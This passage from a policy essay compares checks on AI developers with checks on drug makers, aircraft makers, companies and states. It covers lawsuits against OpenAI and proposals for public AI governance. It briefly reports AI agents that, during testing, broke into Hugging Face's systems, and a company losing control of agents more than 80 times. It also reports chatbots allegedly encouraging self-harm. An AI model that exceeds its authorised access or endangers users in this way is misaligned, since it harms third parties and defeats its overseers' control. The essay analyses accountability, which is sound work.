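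OpenAI now faces the most claims. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued it in their own courts, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Three more suits that month combined claims of product liability, negligence and wrongful death (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

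One family is using OpenAI's own published rules to argue that a safer design was possible. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which forbids its models to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user wants but treats medical advice less strictly. They argue that this shows OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit. If this argument succeeds, a company's voluntary rules could become evidence against it, which might discourage other developers from publishing theirs.

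OpenAI usually responds that it did not cause the harm. Adam Raine's parents claim that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

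The closest cases to that of the hospital patient come from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. The victims were strangers to OpenAI, and they or their families accuse it of negligence. In September, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported the premier's claim that the company had walked away from mediation, leading witnesses to file 30 more suits. OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia, which is also suing, has had to argue that its case belongs in an American court, on the grounds that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal records are in the United States (Capriel 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

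The plaintiffs have already won public access to the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. On December 3 a federal judge ordered their release, except for narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to keep all of them sealed. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but none of the American disclosure laws would have required the company to publish those logs.

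### Agents that broke into other companies

On September 29, a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. Under a 2025 California law, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

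The weakest part of LASST's case may be its claim that it was itself harmed. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

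California's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. On November 16, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

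The case shows how a court could do more than fine a developer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But he also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it develops and tests models. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. Such an order would work as a veto while it lasted. By the beginning of December, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law in the Hugging Face attack.

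Bonta's case also covers conduct that most product claims do not. OpenAI was testing the agents internally, so the victims were not using a product it had sold them. If he wins, developers will have to consider their liability for internal deployment as well as public release.

### Safe harbours and federal law

Some legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions, which is known as a safe harbour. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. A developer that published specified information about its model would be immune from many claims over errors, unless it had acted recklessly. Supporters say that professionals are better placed to catch errors, and that developers need to know what the law expects of them. The argument about catching errors is more convincing when a doctor can check the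 model's diagnosis than when the error harms a bystander who never saw the model.

Whether a safe harbour makes people safer depends on its conditions. In the earlier example, a law that granted immunity in return for the $50 million safeguard would leave the developer with a $30 million profit and a much safer model. If the law required only a published report, the developer would skip the safeguard and release the dangerous version. Even a well-chosen condition could soon become outdated, and an immune developer would have little financial reason to do more than the condition required.

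Congress could also override state law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which failed that July, according to California Attorney General Bonta, who opposed it. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself abolish a family's right to sue. Any new federal law would need to specify whether it replaces only state safety statutes or also the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. Replacing both without a federal right to compensation would leave victims worse off.

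### Does paying damages make power less arbitrary?

Courts do well on several of the five questions. Judges do not depend on the developer for their jobs, they usually publish reasons, and the victim can start a case without an official's permission. Liability is the only check so far that gives the hospital patient a right of her own against the developer. But the rules are often too vague to guide a release. A developer may not learn whether it took "reasonable" care until a jury decides several years later. If the two sides settle, as they did in the Character.AI cases, the court may never decide who was right.

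Pettit (1996) defines domination partly as the ability to interfere with impunity and at will. Liability reduces a developer's impunity but does much less to prevent it from interfering at will, because a developer that can afford the damages may still choose to expose people to the danger. Similarly, a master who had to pay his slave for every injury would probably injure him less often, but would still decide whether to injure him. Pettit could consider the payment an improvement without regarding the slave as free.

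Lovett would view liability more favourably if courts applied the rules reliably enough for developers to predict the consequences they would face. Courts do not do so at present, because a victim needs evidence, a lawyer and a developer with money. Even a victim with a strong case would recover little from a bankrupt company. Damages are also a poor substitute for control when the harm is fatal.

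Liability also compensates only people whom a release has harmed. A patient who would have benefited from a model that the developer withheld can hardly ever sue, because companies generally have no legal duty to offer their products. Stricter liability would therefore give developers more reason to consider the patients a new model might harm, without adding any reason to consider those it might help treat.

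## How these checks compare with those on companies and on states

Drug companies also pay damages when their products injure people, but American law does not let them decide alone whether their sales justify that cost. They need permission to sell, as do aircraft makers. Most other companies face weaker checks, closer to those on AI developers. Governments are also worth comparing, because people have been trying to restrain them for much longer.

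### Drug approval

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) bars anyone from selling a new drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), this means well-controlled trials, which separate the drug's effect from placebo effects, biased observation and natural recovery. Without such evidence the FDA must refuse approval, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous. An American AI developer, by contrast, can release a model unless an official has both a reason and the legal power to stop it.

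The 1938 law originally worked more like OpenAI's plan for testing models. A company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval. It also made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973). A company can challenge a refusal in court.

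For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. Suppose one drug in ten works, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. About 20% of the drugs that passed would be useless if the FDA required one trial, and fewer than 1% if it required two.

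In June 2026 the FDA proposed that one persuasive trial should normally be enough if the company also has confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA also warns in the draft about relying on one trial, because the usual threshold may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work.

In February, two senior FDA officials announced in a medical journal that the agency would shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who asked whether they had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, was less troubled, because more than half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence. But Pitts had a point about procedure, because Congress requires "substantial evidence"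 and officials can change how much evidence that means in practice. Even a well-established licensing law therefore leaves them considerable discretion.

The FDA can withdraw a drug after giving the company notice and a hearing, and it must state its findings. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately, but must do so personally and offer the company a quick hearing. A law on AI models could similarly provide for a short suspension followed by a full review.

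A company that resists can delay the withdrawal of a product's approval for years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on early evidence and on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial did not confirm any benefit, and in 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug. The maker asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. Outside experts voted 14 to 1 against the drug, according to Michigan Public (2023). The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, noting that some of the drug was already in circulation.

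China's filing rules and Amodei's proposed licence are the AI checks closest to drug approval. But a drug mainly endangers the people who take it, who can refuse it, and researchers can test it on volunteers and count the side effects. Criminals can use a model to attack people who never chose to use it, and no trial can establish how many they will attack, because that depends on what they decide to do.

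Approval also takes time. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions the long-running complaint that strict reviews since 1962 have caused a "drug lag", depriving patients of useful treatments. Delay could be an even bigger problem for AI, because many models stay at the frontier for less than ten months, the FDA's usual target for reviewing an ordinary new drug.

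### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it. The agency does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, acknowledges that the safety record had been excellent while this arrangement was in place.

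Boeing gave its 737 MAX new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without pilot command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2021). But weaknesses in that process had left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software (AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)). The trade site World of Aviation reports that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees.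 The FAA could veto the design, but it depended on Boeing for much of the information it needed to use that veto well.

The FAA was also slow to reverse its decision. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the FAA later evaluated the repaired aircraft.

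A grounding order works because airlines obey it and officials know where the planes are. An order to withdraw a model from the developer's own servers is similar. Delegated certification resembles OpenAI's plan for the government to rely partly on developers' measurements. Amodei's suggestion of licensed private testers could also resemble it if developers chose and paid the testers. The MAX case is a strong argument for giving officials the staff and access to repeat a developer's most important tests.

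### Directors' duties

Most companies can launch a product without a licence, but their directors have a duty to watch for serious problems. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company, a Delaware court concluded that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to such problems. Shareholders can win a claim only if the directors set up no such system or knowingly ignored its warnings, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

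*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made this duty more demanding. Three people died after Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because safe food was "mission critical" for an ice cream company.

In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed a similar shareholder suit against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had failed to respond properly to the first 737 MAX crash. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

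These suits cannot stop a launch, but they can make directors ask about safety before approving one. The board committees in the White House Accord would serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors are already subject to Delaware law, so a director who never asked for a model's test results might have reason to worry about a lawsuit.

Directors' duty is strongest where their company has broken the law, because judges are reluctant to punish them for taking business risks. California's rule that a developer must follow its own safety framework may therefore help shareholders as well as officials. But a hospital patient who owns no shares cannot sue for a breach of this duty.

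### Competition law and worker representation

Competition law can stop some corporate decisions before they take effect. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and officials can ask a court to block the deal. In December 2021, the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from buying Arm, a chip designer, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. Courts can also break up a monopoly, as they did with Standard Oil in 1911, but they rarely do.

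Proposals to make AI developers wait before deploying a model resemble the waiting period for mergers. However, competition officials assess whether a deal would harm competition, not whether a product is dangerous. They could use merger law to stop one AI developer from buying another, but not to keep the buyer's next model off the market.

More competition can make dangerous releases more likely. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of five developers would release a harmful model was 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. Competition makes customers less dependent on any one company, but it also means that bystanders depend on the judgement of more companies.

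In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers normally elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can require them to get its approval for major decisions. The shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie, so the workers usually need support from at least one shareholder representative to win. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the board.

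No frontier developer in the United States has an equivalent to the seats that workers hold on German company boards. Anthropic's Class E shares give its employees limited voting rights, and OpenAI's staff had great influence in 2023 because they could threaten to leave. Board seats would give workers a regular vote that did not depend on such a threat. If managers needed the board's approval to release a model, worker representatives could vote against the release.

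Directors elected by workers might not protect outsiders, though. Workers elected half of Volkswagen's supervisory board when the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Those directors may not have known about the software, but workers also depend on sales for their jobs. The extra pollution affected anyone who lived near a busy road, including people who had never owned a Volkswagen.

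### Checks on states

Elections let citizens replace the people who govern them and so change what the government does. They can fail if a government rigs the voting rules or if a majority supports the mistreatment of a minority. They also usually come after the government has made its decision. The closest equivalent at most AI companies is the election of directors, in which shareholders with more shares usually get more votes.

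The separation of powers is meant to prevent one official from making a rule, applying it and judging the result. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized the seizure, and he returned the mills less than two months after taking them. The separation of powers is less effective when a legislature has already given the executive broad authority, as Congress did with export controls, or when members of the president's party do not want to challenge him.

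A frontier developer usually writes its own safety framework, applies it and judges the result. Embedded evaluators and independent board committees separate these jobs a little, but neither can make rules the company must follow.

Courts also enforce rights that a majority cannot vote away. In June 1971, the government obtained an order stopping the New York Times from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later, so judges can act quickly even in a case about national security. But courts can also fail to protect those rights when people most need them, as in *Korematsu* (1944), when the Supreme Court upheld the order excluding Japanese Americans from much of the West Coast. It did not repudiate that decision until 2018. Damages claims are the closest AI equivalent because they let affected people go to a judge without an official's permission,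 but they come much later.

Emergencies are especially dangerous because they give governments a good reason to act before anyone can object. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept an emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him.

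After the statute behind American export controls expired, presidents also relied on an emergency declared in 2001 to keep the controls running until 2018. Lutnick acted under the law that replaced this arrangement. Developers' safety frameworks contain something like emergency powers. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to relax some precautions because of what rivals are doing, and each decides for itself when the exception applies. An independent body could judge whether the facts justify the exception, as a court or legislature can with a national emergency.

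### Whether a company is like a government

In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so most employers govern their workers. She calls this government private because the workers have little say in how it operates. People can be protected from such power by the ability to leave, rules that bind those in charge, guaranteed rights, or a voice in decisions.

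*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, argues that firms and states are similar enough that the reasons for democracy in one also apply to the other. Both make binding decisions for the people in them. Ferreras has proposed giving a company two chambers, one for investors and one for workers. Major decisions would need a majority in each.

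These arguments are mainly about workers who take orders. A hospital patient takes no orders from Anthropic, so the arguments do not directly show that she should have a vote on its models. Releasing a dangerous model is more like a state exposing people to harm without giving them orders. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote in American elections.

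Critics of the analogy often object that leaving a company is much easier than leaving a country. Anderson replies that Mussolini was still a dictator even though people could emigrate from Italy. Her answer is less convincing for a customer who can easily switch chatbots than for a worker who needs her job. This difference between companies and states disappears for people who are neither customers nor workers, such as the fishermen and the patient, because they had no relationship to end.

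**Coercion.** Companies cannot tax or imprison people. This difference is important because a state can use its power over almost any part of a person's life. But people can be harmed without being coerced. The fallout endangered the fishermen although nobody had ordered them to do anything, and a model that helps criminals attack a hospital is also dangerous to people it does not coerce.

The difference matters more for the choice of remedy. A state has no ordinary legislature above it, so its own constitution has to provide the checks, whereas a company is already under a government that can regulate its products. This is a good reason to prefer something like drug approval to building a state's internal checks into each AI developer. The reason is weaker where a government has no authority over the developer or cannot control the model. For example, Portugal has no vote on American law,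 and no government can recall published weights.

Companies have legal rights against the state, while a government agency normally cannot claim rights against the citizens it governs. An official who wants to block a model must therefore respect the developer's property and give the developer a fair hearing. Publishing a model may also count as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that export controls on publishing encryption code violated the right to free speech, but it later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The argument is harder to make for model weights, because people cannot read them as they can computer code, and the question remains unsettled.

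The patient's constitutional rights are of little use against an American developer, because most of them bind only the government. Europeans may have a claim against their own governments. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to protect people living beside a rubbish tip, where an explosion killed 39. It said the state's duty covered dangerous activities, whether public or not. A patient in Lisbon might cite this case to argue that Portugal must protect her from dangerous models, but Portugal may be unable to stop the release.

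### The checks side by side

In this table, "release" also means the sale of a product or a decision by a company or state, and "developer" also means whoever makes that decision. Question marks indicate uncertain entries.

| Check | Acts before release | Can reverse | Independent of the developer | Open to contestation by affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Mostly; company fees fund much of the work | Partly; patients can comment |
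| Aircraft certification | Yes | Yes, by grounding | Partly; makers do some of the checking | Little (?) |
| Suits over directors' oversight | No | No | Yes | Shareholders only |
| Merger control | Yes, through a court | Sometimes | Yes | Customers and rivals can sue |
| German worker seats | Yes, with enough votes | Yes, with enough votes | Partly | Workers only |
| Elections | Rarely | Yes, by changing the government | Yes, if they are fair | Citizens only |
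| Courts enforcing rights | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the law lets them sue |
| Limits on emergency powers | Rarely | Sometimes | Partly | Mainly through courts (?) |
| Vote among rival developers | Yes, if binding (?) | No | Partly | No |
| AI companies' boards and trusts | Yes | Yes, except open weights | Partly | No |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Yes | Yes, except open weights | No | No |
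| Outside evaluators | Advice only | No | Partly | No |
| US state disclosure laws | Disclosure only | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties, but no veto | Yes, except open weights | Yes | Little (?) |
| China's filing rules | Yes | Yes, except open weights | Yes | Little (?) |
| US export controls | Possibly (?) | Yes, except open weights | Yes | Very little |
| Amodei's proposed US veto | Yes | Yes, except open weights | Depends on the testers (?) | Depends on the right of appeal (?) |
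| Damages claims | No | Rarely, by injunction (?) | Yes | Yes, after harm |

The entry for export controls is uncertain because the Commerce Department used them in June on models already on sale, and no court decided whether it had that power. The entry for damages claims could change if California or Florida persuades a judge to restrict how OpenAI develops its models.

The last column is the weakest for AI. Regulators can be independent of a developer without giving bystanders any way to challenge their decisions.

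### Proposals to share power over AI

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to apply checks and balances to four groups: the people, the state, businesses and AI systems. They count AI systems separately because these systems increasingly make decisions that people used to make. The state can ban an AI system, for instance, and people can refuse to use it. Businesses can check the state by lobbying or by controlling computers it relies on, so a check is not always good for the public.

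One proposal follows James Madison, one of the main authors of the US Constitution, in dividing authority between local and central institutions. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and AI systems' permission to make decisions would expire unless renewed. A central oversight body could demand documents, and some decisions, such as criminal sentences, could be off limits to AI.

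The oversight body and the expiry dates would be useful for model releases. An authority that could demand a developer's test results would depend less than the FAA did on what the company chose to explain. If permission were temporary, the developer would have to justify keeping a model on sale, and officials would not have to prove that it should be withdrawn. But an expiry date would not stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.

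The local veto is less promising. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare it to environmental impact statements that let communities reject public projects. Under American federal law, however, an agency only has to consider and publish the likely effects in such a statement, and can then go ahead with the project. A town with a real veto could keep a model out of its hospital, but it could not stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack that hospital.

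Treating AI systems as a fourth group could also make it less clear who is responsible. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that these systems are persons, and they leave the details of accountability to later work. For a release, at least, the company's managers are still responsible.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, proposes giving the public a continuing role in regulation. Under co-governance, ordinary people share decision-making power, help set the agenda, and meet regularly for months or years. This is more demanding than a citizens' panel that answers one question and disbands. The chapter cites evidence that involving residents made water and sanitation projects in Brazilian cities more effective and less corrupt.

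Members of a permanent body would have time to learn about AI, and a developer could not so easily control what they discussed. But the people a model might affect are much harder to identify than the people who use a city's water. The chapter argues that everyone needs to be represented because AI will affect everyone, and that makes it hard to decide who the members should be. The members would also need some independence from the officials who chose them.

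The chapter treats the wish to protect open-source AI as evidence that people want power over the technology to be widely shared. Open weights let many people use and change a model, but they give bystanders no control over the decision to publish it.

### Company constitutions without a public author

Technology companies often imitate public institutions by publishing rules, hearing appeals and, in Meta's case, funding a board that works rather like a court. Anthropic calls the principles it uses to train Claude a constitution. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) accepts that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary. But they justify only how the company uses its power and leave open why it should have that power.

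Abiri distinguishes "thin" from "thick" legality. Thin legality means clear, stable and published rules that decision-makers apply consistently. Thick legality also requires a political community to make the rules through institutions it recognises, give reasons the public can understand, and let people challenge decisions. A safety framework could achieve thin legality if the developer stopped changing it whenever it became inconvenient. It could not achieve thick legality through better wording, because the developer would still have written the rules.

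This is close to the disagreement between Lovett and Pettit, but Abiri is interested in whether people accept power as rightful rather than whether it is arbitrary. He cites research in China which found that legal form alone made people more willing to accept policies, including online censorship. Company rulebooks might reassure the public in the same way without giving it any control. Abiri warns of this danger himself, saying that rules and review boards can become a form of theatre.

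Abiri's alternative is "public constitutional AI". A legislature, regulator or other recognised public body would adopt the principles a model must follow, publish its reasons and revise the principles through public procedures. Representative panels could help draft the principles, and the public body would have to consider their proposals and explain any changes. People could also ask an impartial reviewer to reconsider decisions made under the rules. Abiri doubts that one set of rules would satisfy the whole world, so he suggests national rules with local additions.

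This would give the public much more authority than Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI exercise did. It might also make public the disagreements that a company can settle privately. A majority could choose principles that a minority finds oppressive, so the arrangement would still need courts and rights.

Public rules for how a model behaves would not be enough for models with open weights, because users can retrain them to break the rules. The Harvard Law Review chapter cites an estimate by Palisade Research, a non-profit, that removing the safeguards from even the largest open model cost about $200. The public would therefore need to write the rule on whether a developer may publish such a model at all.
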